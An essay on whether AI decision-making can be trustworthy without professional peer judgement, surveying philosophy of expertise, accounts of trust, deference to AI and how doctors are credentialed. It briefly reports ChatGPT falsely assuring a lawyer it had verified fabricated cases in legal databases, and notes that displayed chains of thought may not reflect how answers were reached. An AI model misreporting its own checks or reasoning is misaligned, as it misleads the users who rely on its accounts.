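# What "trustworthy" can mean for AI decisions when no professional body can judge them

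## The question, and the terms it needs

Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust. When doctors, engineers or lawyers make decisions for other people, much of the evidence that they deserve trust comes from colleagues in their profession, who examine newcomers, admit some of them to practice and can later expel them. AI systems now make or shape similar decisions, including ones about prescriptions, driving and bail. They belong to no profession, and often no one is in a position to judge them as a colleague would. Either such systems cannot be trustworthy, or there must be some basis other than the judgement of peers for calling them so.

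Engineers argued over this on the web forum of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, in a thread titled *By 2033, will Human-Level AI decision making be regarded as 'trustworthy'?*. One member suggested that a trustworthy decision is one made by a professional whose peers have judged them competent. The member concluded that AI can never be trustworthy on that definition, because there is no one to judge its performance. Another member replied that getting the answer right matters more, since a group can judge someone competent who is not. This member asked whether we should ignore a medical bot that diagnoses illness more accurately than a doctor just because the doctor disagrees with it.

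The first member's argument, set out in steps, is this:

1. A decision-maker is trustworthy only if its peers have judged it competent.
2. Nobody can ever be in a position to judge an AI system as peers judge a professional.
3. So no AI system can ever be trustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is stronger than what the member wrote. "There is no one to judge it" describes the present, but the "never" in premise 2 requires a reason why nobody could judge it later.

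The instinct behind premise 1 is common. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) reports that some respondents thought a system deserves more trust where human experts can evaluate its output. The second member raises two objections to the premise. The weaker one is that peers sometimes approve the incompetent, which shows only that peer approval is not enough, and the argument doesn't need it to be enough. The stronger one is the medical bot, a case where we seem to have good reason to follow a decision-maker that no peers have approved. Philosophers of expertise mostly agree with the second member. Grundmann, in *Experts*, distinguishes being an expert from having the reputation of one, since unrecognised geniuses lack the reputation and charlatans have it. His example of a strange but real expert is the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems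 without having proofs of them.

Still, the bot example assumes that someone knows the bot is more accurate. To know that, someone must have established what the patients had, and quite often that person will be a doctor. A further suggestion in the thread was to add each mistaken case to the program's training data, "assuming it is wrong of course". Another reply read, "What is right? Not everything has a clear answer."

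### The terms

Reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, without any view about its motives. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives the example of an online shop whose website lists a product as out of stock. He believes the website, plans accordingly, and would not be shocked to find it wrong.

Trust means relying on someone or something and expecting it to honour a commitment or obligation, so that failure can count as betrayal. Muralidharan (2023) argues that you would not trust your car to a mechanic who repairs cars properly but refuses to take responsibility for his mistakes. Some philosophers dispute that trust requires this added expectation, and whether a machine could meet it is also disputed. Trustworthy means deserving trust, whether or not anyone gives it. A careful babysitter who has just moved to town is trustworthy before any family there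 has hired her. People can also trust a swindler who doesn't deserve it. A ground is evidence or an arrangement that makes trust reasonable, such as a reference from the babysitter's last family.

A peer body is a group of qualified practitioners with authority to judge whether someone is competent to practise. For example, the IET's panels decide whether an engineer may call herself Chartered. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a person, system or assessor meets a standard. In Britain, the government authorises certain garages to carry out the annual roadworthiness test and certify the cars that pass.

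Ground truth is the fact that shows whether a decision was right or wrong. For yesterday's rain forecast, it is whether it rained. An outcome record is a record of what followed from past decisions, such as a roofer's list of which of his roofs leaked. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which a system's decision matches a human reviewer's. If a trainee marks 100 exam scripts and gives the same grade as the senior examiner on 90, the agreement rate is 90%, even if the senior examiner is bad at grading.

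The comparator is the person, group or rule the system is measured against. A satnav may beat a tourist with a map but lose to a local taxi driver. One IET contributor thought that matching the human failure rate would probably not be enough, since a buyer might as well keep the human and save the money, and asked how much better the system must be. The choice of comparator matters whenever a company reports a safety figure. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, claims fewer injuries than what the Royal Academy of Engineering calls "an average competent human", and an average driver is easier to beat than a good one.

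### What a novice can go on

If premise 1 is false, people without a peer body's verdict need other evidence. The standard list of such evidence comes from *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a paper on how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. Goldman stipulates that the layperson stays a layperson because they lack the time, money or ability to become an expert. Scientists who assess one another are better placed, because each can start from their own opinions about the subject. Peer judgement works the same way, so without peers everyone is in the layperson's position.

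Goldman starts with the experts' arguments. A novice usually cannot check the premises, or how well they support the conclusion, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. This is weak evidence of greater expertise. Quick, polished answers are even weaker evidence, since coaching can produce them. An AI system can offer explanations in any quantity, and they are always polished. A participant in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what lay users want from AI explanations, pointed out that judging a medical analysis takes medical knowledge even when the reasoning is laid out. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers for citing nonexistent judicial opinions that ChatGPT had generated. Magnus recounts that one of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it generated an assurance that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it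 could not access.

Agreement from other experts looks more solid, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it is. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. How far that should move the novice depends on a ratio: the probability that X would believe H if H were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if H were false. If a second expert, Y, concurs, the novice may multiply that ratio by another one:

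P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. X's acceptance is then 4 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. If Y is equally good, works independently and also accepts the claim, the combined ratio is 16. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement is certain whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. For AI, the counterpart of Y is a second model, or the same model asked again, that gives the same answer. Models that learned from much the same text may well share mistakes, so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. The same concern applies when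 a system built to imitate doctors agrees with them.

Goldman's third source is appraisal by "meta-experts", people qualified to rate experts. He counts credentials as a special case, because a degree or professional accreditation shows that established practitioners found the candidate in command of their methods and basic facts. AI systems have test scores, regulators' clearances and endorsements instead. Some *EUCA* participants asked for this kind of evidence, including peer reviews, endorsements and the company's standing. But a credential is useful because the person who earned it is recognisably the same person a year later. Magnus points out that engineers may alter a chatbot between one conversation and the next, and that a finding about ChatGPT does not carry over to Gemini. He also denies that a chatbot could be an authority at all, because it models only discourse and not the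 world. This second claim relies on how chatbots worked in 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't settle whether a chatbot could be an authority, because reliability may be enough. Grundmann thinks lay mathematicians should have deferred to Ramanujan because he was so reliable, even though he could not show his working.

Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A program has no salary or career to protect, but its vendor has a lot at stake and often supplies the performance figures. Bias that runs through a whole field is harder to spot, and training data can carry it into software. An IET contributor recalled Amazon's attempt to sort CVs with a system that learned from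 the company's existing high-flyers. By his account, it picked white men of a certain educational background because those were the people earlier managers had promoted.

That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes judge a track record without expertise, because a claim they can't assess at one time may be obvious later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day could confirm it. Anyone can also tell whether a repaired air conditioner works or a moon landing has succeeded, and a moon landing could hardly be the result of lucky guessing. AI systems can offer plenty of this kind of evidence, either as accuracy on test cases held back from training, which most *EUCA* participants asked for, or as a record of outcomes. Sometimes the user can check an answer immediately.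 The Bullshit Machines, a website about chatbots, gives the example of asking ChatGPT for the very long book about a man obsessed with killing a whale. Someone who had forgotten the title will recognise *Moby-Dick*. No single accuracy figure covers a chatbot, though, since, as Magnus notes, its error rate varies with the topic and even with the wording of the question.

### Whether it takes an expert to use the list

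Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*), argues that Goldman's sources fail where people most need them. He agrees that they are the right things to look at, but argues that using them well already takes expertise. A well-prepared industry spokesman will out-argue a real scientist who is a poor debater. To know whether agreeing experts are independent enough, you have to know how much deference is normal in their subfield. Both sides of a lasting dispute can produce people with excellent credentials, and each side accuses the other of bias. Track records are also hard to judge when the evidence conflicts. For example, researchers have attributed at least 10,000 extra suicides and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths to the 2008 recession, while other evidence suggests that overall mortality falls in recessions.

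Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgement in someone else's field, and Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts is just as unreliable. He says that when we rely on credentials and consensus, we extend trust we already have, from a university to its graduates or from a journal to its articles. People who start out trusting the wrong institutions will reach wrong conclusions by the same procedure. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also holds that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. The problem already arises when AI is used for office work. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) observes that a beginner may be unable to evaluate a spreadsheet model built by an AI system, and will have to take the results on trust.

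Much of this seems right, but it has limits. Levy is mainly concerned with long-running disputes, such as the one over climate change, and he allows that a visible record can help someone choose between two mechanics. But he points out that working brake pads are evidence that the mechanic can fit them, not that you needed new ones. So his objection is strong only when the result is invisible or in dispute. He also suggests that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it. That is plausible for an old controversy, but much less so for an AI system released last month, because nobody may have run the easy checks yet.

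The novice doesn't have to apply the list in person, either. Levy proposes building institutions that make the outward signs of trustworthiness match reliability, as trade associations and stock exchanges did once buyers no longer knew their sellers. (Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield object that his wider programme demands uncritical deference to apparent experts; Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that they misdescribe it.) An accreditor could examine an AI system on everyone's behalf, but only with expertise that, according to premise 2, nobody has.

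### Four meanings of "no peer body can assess it"

Premise 2 runs together several situations that call for different remedies.

- No body has authority over the system. An engineering institution can refuse to register a person, but it may have no power to approve or ban a program.
- A competent body exists and nobody asks it. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool on the vendor's word when its own specialists could have tested it in a week.
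- The members of the body cannot follow the work, because it is too difficult, too long or too fast for them. The beginner with the spreadsheet is in this position, and for some AI output the leading specialists may be as well.
- The members disagree and no fact settles the matter. In another branch of *By 2033, will Human-Level AI decision making be regarded as 'trustworthy'?*, a functional safety assessor (someone who checks that engineered systems fail safely) took recruitment as his example. The results take years to appear, they are hard to measure even then, and who decides which engineers were the "best"?

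A legislature can create authority and a hospital can ask for a review, so neither gap justifies the word "never". Work that reviewers cannot follow is a stronger reason to say "never", unless tools or a different kind of check can replace their understanding. Disagreement that no fact can settle is the hardest of the four problems to resolve. But it affects human professionals just as much, and people do not usually conclude that no recruiter can be trustworthy.

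### Two questions that sort the cases

The discussion below relies mainly on two questions: whether qualified people can judge the decision, and whether anyone ever learns its outcome. For a mathematical proof, the outcome is whether the proof is valid.

| | Someone learns the outcome | Nobody learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified people can judge the decision** | Doctors judging doctors; Utah's prescription pilots; examinations for clinical AI; an AI law firm | Pretrial risk scores |
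| **Qualified people cannot judge it, or cannot keep up** | Driverless cars; mathematical proofs | Battlefield triage; systems stronger than their judges |

Decisions differ in whether experts can judge them and whether anyone can see how they turn out. Doctors can assess a colleague's work and see whether the patients get better. They can also judge whether Utah's AI system should have renewed a prescription, and a bad renewal may eventually show in the patient's health. When a clinical AI sits a clinician's examination, the examiners know the subject, and once it is in use someone can follow its patients' progress. Judges can assess a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again, but once a court detains the defendant, nobody learns what he would have done. Driverless cars make too many manoeuvres for anyone to review each one, but people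 notice crashes and can count them. AI systems can produce proofs faster than mathematicians can referee them, but a computer can check any proof in a suitable formal language. In battlefield triage, experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first, and nobody finds out how the casualties would have fared in a different order. A system stronger than all its available judges may give answers that no one can assess, with consequences that no one can trace. Lawyers can judge an AI law firm's letters and filings, and the client learns whether the claim succeeded, but much of the reason to trust such a firm comes from the people who have to answer for it.

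## Whether a machine can be trustworthy or only reliable

Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Several of the proposed requirements, such as goodwill, are things only people seem to have. If trust does require one of them, an AI system could make flawless decisions for decades without being trustworthy.

Suppose a clinic uses a program to handle repeat prescriptions. For each request, the program either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor, and it chooses correctly 99 times in 100. It can't explain its choices and has no stake in anyone's health. It has just renewed Ruth's prescription for blood pressure tablets.

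### Goodwill and commitment

In an influential 1986 account, summarised in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023), Annette Baier argued that a trustworthy person keeps her commitments out of goodwill towards the people relying on her. Karen Jones added in 1996 that we expect the person we trust to be moved by the thought that we are counting on her. Goodwill would explain why broken trust feels like betrayal. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal trouble. They can rely on him, and he can disappoint them, but he can't betray them because they never trusted him.

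Ryan uses this distinction to argue that nobody can trust AI. He finds that all the main accounts of trust share three conditions: the person trusting is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if the other fails. AI can meet all three. But goodwill accounts also require the trusted party to care, and AI has no feelings. What Ryan calls normative accounts require someone who ought to do the thing and can be blamed for not doing it, and he denies that software can be blamed. A third group of accounts treats trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do. Both Ruth's program and a lift meet that standard, and Ryan concludes that prediction alone is just reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medical systems.

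Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that, on this view, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is trustworthy, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. The view therefore doesn't imply that AI is untrustworthy in the way a liar is. They also describe an attempt by Ferrario and colleagues to keep the word, which says that a doctor trusts a medical AI when she relies on it and no longer monitors it. This gives trust a meaning beyond reliance, but it doesn't show that the AI deserves trust, because a lazy doctor might stop monitoring a bad program.

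Simion and Kelp object that goodwill accounts are too centred on human beings. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no even if the car has no psychology. Simion and Kelp also quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's observation that we often trust people without knowing much about their psychology. Ruth, for example, may trust her pharmacist without knowing whether the pharmacist likes her.

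Ryan argues that people can say they trust a machine, but that their trust is misplaced. When a computer won't start, he says, its owner may be disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed. This seems right about betrayal, but it doesn't show that calling something trustworthy must imply that it could betray us. His stronger, practical reason is that calling a machine trustworthy may make it easier for its makers to shift responsibility onto it. He also limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Today's general-purpose chatbots don't fit that description well, although anyone who calls them trustworthy would still need to answer his point about feeling.

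Katherine Hawley's account seems easier to apply to machines because it doesn't depend on motives. In her view, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments by being careful about which ones she takes on and then keeping them. Software makes no promises, but perhaps a program could count as "committed" to whatever its designers intended it to do.

Simion and Kelp reject this extension. They imagine a cancer-detection system with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its design specifies, so it keeps all its commitments, yet nobody would call it as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. Hawley can say that people take on commitments with a role, as they do when they become doctors. But there is no design plan for cancer-detection systems in general, so it's hard to see where a machine's role-based commitments would come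 from. Simion and Kelp add that a self-driving car that never agreed to take anyone anywhere would break no commitments but wouldn't be trustworthy. This last objection may also count against Hawley's account of people, since a person who never promises anything isn't obviously trustworthy.

### Whether reliability is enough

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) agree with Ryan that AI can't be trustworthy in the moral sense, which they define as doing the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that it doesn't need to be, because users need reliability instead. They define reliability as consistent competence, meaning that the system succeeds at its task and would still succeed if the circumstances were different in relevant ways. So it isn't quite enough that Ruth's program scored 99 in 100 last year. It must also be able to make the right choice if she were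 older or on a higher dose.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score to help child-welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, but otherwise a staff member, the screener, decides. The screener has to judge when to go along with the score. They argue that replacing the tool with a morally perfect human being wouldn't help, because nobody else could tell from that person's good character whether a particular score was accurate. It also wouldn't help if the tool had emotions and reported that fear had led it to score a case 15 out of 20, because the screener would still have to find out what was frightening about the case.

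Dorsch and Deroy would rather give the screener a measure of reliability, and they cite findings that such measures help people judge when to rely on a system. One example is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of all positive cases that the system flags. But the F1 score is the same for every case, so the screener can use it to judge how much to rely on the tool in general, not to identify which of the tool's individual scores to doubt.

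Dorsch and Deroy do think moral trustworthiness is useful among people. If your partner has never cut hair, you can't rely on their skill, but you may let them cut yours because you know they will be careful. Their character substitutes for a record of skill. Dorsch and Deroy say the AI systems they have in mind don't need this substitute, because developers train them on data with a ground truth and can establish how reliable they are.

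That restriction matters because the Allegheny score estimates how likely child-welfare services are to become involved with a family later, not whether a child is in danger. The score also tends to rise as allegations accumulate, even when they come from parents in a custody dispute who keep reporting each other. A tool could predict involvement very reliably and still be a poor guide to danger. Ruth's program has a different problem. When a new drug comes onto the market, the program is as inexperienced as the partner with the scissors, and it has no concern for her to make up for that.

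Computational reliabilism also puts reliability first, but it addresses a different question, which is what justifies believing a particular output. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed the view for computer simulations, and Durán has since applied it to medical AI. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call an algorithm reliable if it is a belief-forming process that consistently gives outputs of scientific value more often than not. On this view, the algorithm's reliability justifies believing one of its outputs, even if nobody can say how the algorithm arrived at it.

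The usual alternative is to look inside the algorithm. Durán and Pozzi reply that we often need a second program to interpret the first, and then we need a reason to believe the second. A third program could check the second, but we would need a reason to believe that one too. Even knowing correctly how the algorithm works may not help much. If we learn that a system labelled a mole as melanoma because it was large and asymmetrical, we still don't know whether the label is right.

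Durán and Pozzi look for evidence of reliability in three places:

- **Technical performance.** For Ruth's program, this would include how its developers collected their data and tested the software.
- **Scientific practice.** The program's rules or training data should reflect sound pharmacology.
- **Scientific debate.** Doctors and pharmacologists should have had the chance to argue about its results, replicate them and say where they don't apply.

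Their example of debate is BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug increased herpes infections in some groups of patients. The team behind the system then became more cautious about recommending it for those patients, which made its claim narrower and better supported.

Durán and Pozzi themselves raise two objections to the view. The first is that a cancer-diagnosis system may misdiagnose one patient with cancer as healthy and still count as reliable, and it isn't clear that doctors should keep using it as before. The second is that assessors may have only a few of the relevant indicators and may give those too much weight. They reply that the indicators come from independent sources and that people take an active part in assessing them. This reply helps with the second objection but does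 little to answer the first.

"More often than not" is also a very low bar for medicine, since a process that is right 51 times in 100 could pass. Even 99 in 100 may be less impressive than it sounds. If 97 of every 100 requests to the clinic ought to go through, a program that renewed everything would be right 97% of the time. The kind of mistake matters too. A program that is right 99% of the time will make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests. The doctors lose some time if these are all needless referrals, but patients may be seriously harmed if they are all renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

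For some decisions, no degree of reliability is enough. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. They are willing to call it reliable, but a judge who imprisoned someone because of the shape of his nose would be denying him a fair hearing.

### Obligations without a mind

Simion and Kelp try to define trustworthiness so that it requires more than reliability but doesn't require feelings. On their account, an AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet the obligations its function gives it for that task, and the closer it comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy it is at the task. It is simply "trustworthy" if it comes close enough on all the relevant tasks. The context determines which tasks are relevant and how close is close enough, so a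 hospital's managers and its patients may set different thresholds.

A thing's function can come from its designer's intentions or from its history. We still have knives, for example, because they have cut things, which has benefited people. When the two sources conflict, Simion and Kelp say that history takes priority. They apply this to the system that can't see simple tumours. It works as its designers intended, but cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they find tumours, so it fails an obligation that comes with being one.

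They use the same reasoning to decide when people are owed an explanation of a system's decision. Rejected credit applicants probably are, because they need to know how to improve their scores. Patients may not be owed one for a diagnosis, because most would understand little of it. By this standard, it matters little that Ruth's program can't explain its decisions, although a doctor reviewing its work might have a better claim to an explanation than she does.

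One objection is that Simion and Kelp's account still describes only reliability. Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 conference abstract, complain that existing accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full moral agents or reduce it to reliability. They want an account that excludes mere tools, but on Simion and Kelp's view a good kitchen knife would seem to qualify as trustworthy. Simion and Kelp can reply that the tumour example separates trustworthiness from reliability, because a system can reliably do what its designers wanted and still fail its obligations. That real difference explains why a failure is a malfunction, but not why anyone should feel betrayed by it.

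A system can also acquire the wrong function from its history. If clinics keep buying renewal programs because the programs save money, then saving money may be part of the programs' function. Simion and Kelp require that the system's past performance brought some benefit, but lower wage costs would meet that requirement.

Purves and colleagues look outside the software. They treat an AI system as something embedded in an institution, and they limit their account to decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. Whether Ruth should get more tablets is a decision of that kind. A trustworthy system, on their account, meets three conditions:

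- It is competent at the task it has.
- It is responsive to the morally important facts that govern the setting.
- It publicly provides evidence of its competence and its responsiveness.

The face-reading network fails the second condition, since the shape of someone's nose has no bearing on what he deserves. Ruth's program meets the first condition if 99% is good enough. It meets the second if the program and the clinic account for risks such as leaving a patient without medicine over a holiday weekend. If the clinic keeps its figures private, it fails the third.

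Making public evidence part of *deserving* trust is odd. A babysitter who has just moved to town can be trustworthy before anyone has seen her references. A defender could answer that a clinic, unlike a babysitter, makes decisions about strangers who often can't go elsewhere, and so owes them evidence that it decides well. If so, a clinic that hides the evidence is already failing them. This is plausible for hospitals and courts, but much less so for babysitters.

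Ryan might disagree with Purves and colleagues less than it appears. In his view, someone who buys through eBay relies on the website and trusts the company. He could likewise say that Ruth relies on the program and trusts the clinic. Part of the dispute is then about whether "the AI system" includes the people who run it. As a compromise, Zanotti and colleagues suggest keeping the word "trust" for AI but treating it as a separate notion from trust between people, one tied to the ethical choices people make in designing and using a system.

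### What Ruth should do

| Account | What it takes | Ruth's program |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, Jones) | Reliability that comes from goodwill towards the person relying | Can't be trustworthy |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Taking on only commitments one can keep, and keeping them | Not trustworthy, unless its design can count as a commitment |
| Ryan | Confidence, competence, vulnerability, possible betrayal, and either goodwill or a normative commitment | Reliable only |
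| Dorsch and Deroy | For reliance: consistent competence, communicated to the user | Fit to rely on, if 99% holds in changed circumstances and users know the figure |
| Simion and Kelp | A strong enough disposition to meet obligations that come from function | Probably trustworthy, if the context allows one mistake in 100 |
| Purves and colleagues | Competence, responsiveness to morally important facts, public evidence of both | Undecided until the clinic provides evidence |
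| Durán and Pozzi on computational reliabilism | For belief: a process that is right more often than not, judged by several indicators | Belief in the renewal is probably justified |

For an ordinary renewal, Ruth should take the tablets if the 99% figure is sound and nothing about her has changed, whether or not the program is "trustworthy". A philosopher's claim that software has no goodwill would be a poor reason to stop.

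The accounts suggest different questions for her to ask. Purves and colleagues give her a reason to ask the clinic for its figures, and to want a doctor to look at her renewal if the clinic won't share them. Simion and Kelp's account should make her ask what the clinic uses the program for. If the clinic measures success by how few patients reach a doctor, the program may be good at keeping patients away from doctors, even those who need one.

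Goodwill matters most in unusual cases. A doctor who cares about Ruth might notice that she has ordered her tablets two weeks early and ring to ask why. The program won't worry about her, but its developers could have it refer early orders to a doctor. A rule like that can catch some of the problems a caring doctor would notice, but only those that somebody has foreseen. If the program makes a mistake, Ryan seems right that Ruth should want an apology from the clinic, not the software.

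### Following the program or weighing its answer

Doctors have a harder decision than Ruth. When the program disagrees with a doctor, she can drop her own opinion and adopt its answer, or treat the answer as one more piece of evidence. Lange (2025) discusses both options in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He starts from the idea of an epistemic authority, a source that is much better placed than you on some subject and is able and ready to help. He thinks some AI systems could qualify.

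The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons, a view known as preemptionism. Lange's version for AI holds that the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument for it is about track records, and a calculation shows how it works. Suppose the program is right on 99% of requests, a doctor working alone is right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 requests they will disagree about 108 times:

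- program right, doctor wrong: 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 99 requests
- program wrong, doctor right: 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 9 requests

A doctor who overrules the program every time they disagree will correct 9 mistakes and make 99 new ones.

But this shows less than it seems to, because a doctor who weighed both opinions correctly would also side with the program, whose opinion deserves much more weight. The two approaches can lead to different decisions when the doctor knows something specific that the program doesn't. Suppose Ruth mentions that another clinic put her on a new medicine yesterday and that it isn't in her records yet. The doctor now has a fact the program never had, rather than a rival opinion about the same facts, and we can infer little from the 99% figure about cases where the record is wrong.

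Lange argues that replacing one's own reasons with an AI system's judgment is riskier than replacing them with a human expert's. Users may assume that a system with good results already accounts for whatever they know. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns them of a possible mistake, but many AI systems give no such warnings. If the system also gives no reasons, a doctor who has set aside her own has no reasons for the decision. Over time, she may also lose the ability to notice the system's mistakes.

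He therefore prefers to treat AI outputs as adding to the user's reasons. The user defers by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference when the question is outside the area where someone has validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

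This rule is closer to preemptionism than Lange's description of it suggests. When none of the four situations arises, the user follows the system without any weighing. Some preemptionists already accept that doubts about a source's credibility can defeat its authority, which covers much of the rest. The main disagreement seems to be over the fourth situation, where Ruth's new medicine is a good argument for Lange. The difficulty is that the doctor has to know what information the program used. A list of the records would show her that the new medicine wasn't among them, so she doesn't need a full explanation.

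Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its area, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the four situations has arisen. He says some narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

### Deserving trust and attracting it

Zholia Alemi, whose case Durán and Pozzi mention, practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients presumably trusted her because she appeared to be qualified. Software can also have a misleading appearance, for example when it produces text that looks like reasoning.

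Many AI models generate intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This often improves the answer. But studies have found that the text doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out. Users often see only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "analysing".

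Lack and colleagues argue that displaying a chain of thought can encourage deference in two steps. First, text that reads like a person working through a problem makes the system seem able to reason. That alone isn't enough, since people can reason too, and we don't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. The user must also think that the system knows better, and computers' reputation for precision encourages that belief. Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiment, and they say that a displayed chain of thought doesn't necessarily increase deference.

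The experiments they cite mostly concern other kinds of explanation. In one clinical study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that the model must know something they didn't. In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors better resisted its wrong advice. Lack and colleagues conclude that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

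Suppose the clinic adds a feature to Ruth's program that writes a fluent paragraph about her blood pressure with each renewal. Patients and doctors may well trust the program more, although it still makes the same mistake once in every 100 requests. The paragraph would make the program more worthy of reliance only if it helped someone catch that mistake, which the clinic could test by comparing how many errors doctors catch with and without it. Even an accurate account of how the program reached a wrong answer might not lead a doctor to reject that answer. Lack and colleagues are right that explanations can't replace testing. They cite the philosopher Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribe drugs because good clinical studies show that they work, even when the doctors don't know exactly how. But Lack and colleagues also think that developers should not ask models to give users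 reasons for their outputs at all, which seems too strong where an explanation demonstrably helps.

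## How doctors judge doctors, and how well that predicts performance

Most patients have never seen figures on how their doctor's other patients fared. They trust her because the medical profession has examined her and let her practise. Medicine is therefore a good place to test the first premise of the forum argument, that a decision-maker is trustworthy only if its peers have judged it competent. If peer approval is a poor predictor of performance, it is hard to see why an AI system, or anyone else, should need it to be trustworthy.

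### The steps into practice

The details differ between countries, but most of the research comes from the United States. A doctor there starts with a medical degree, which shows that her teachers thought she had learned enough. The country where she trained seems to matter less than one might expect. A study by Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist, looked at about 1.2 million hospital admissions of older Americans. Within 30 days, 11.2% of foreign-trained doctors' patients had died, compared with 11.6% of US-trained doctors' patients. One likely reason is that foreign graduates must pass further selection before they can practise in America.

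The next assessment is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts. State medical boards rely heavily on it when deciding whom to license. Passing shows the public that a doctor could apply a large body of medical knowledge on the day of the test.

During residency, the years of supervised practice after medical school, senior doctors watch her treat patients. Since 2013, accredited programmes have rated trainees twice a year on scales called Milestones, which cover areas such as medical knowledge and communication. Level 4 out of 5 usually means that a trainee is ready to work unsupervised. This step is the closest to what the forum member had in mind, because the people judging her have seen her work.

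She can then seek certification from a specialty board such as the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which requires her to pass a harder examination in her own field. Knowledge goes out of date, so the boards also test doctors later in their careers. In one ABIM assessment, doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter and pass or fail after five years (ABIM, 2025).

Finally, patients can complain and state boards can discipline doctors. A clean record is weak evidence of competence, since it may only mean that nobody noticed or reported the doctor's mistakes. All these inferences also depend on somebody checking the paperwork, as the case of the unqualified psychiatrist Zholia Alemi shows.

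### Reputation and supervisors' ratings

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts can tell which of their colleagues are good. The researchers held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as public health, quarantine and ecology. After briefly describing their training and experience, the participants privately scored themselves and the others from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, saw and usually discussed one another's answers, and answered again. The researchers knew the right answers from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases.

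The participants agreed about who the experts were, even in workshops where most of them had never met. The correlation between people's scores for themselves and their peers' scores for them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the correlation between peers' scores and accuracy was never stronger than 0.47 and was statistically insignificant in every workshop. Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance.

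Their figures support peer judgement slightly more than that. In 9 of the 12 comparisons (six workshops, two rounds of answers), people with higher status were at least a little more accurate. In a group of 20, a correlation must be about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the workshops could easily have missed a modest relationship. The average correlation across workshops, weighted by size, is about 0.18, with higher status going with greater accuracy. If that is the true figure, status accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy, which still isn't much to base trust on.

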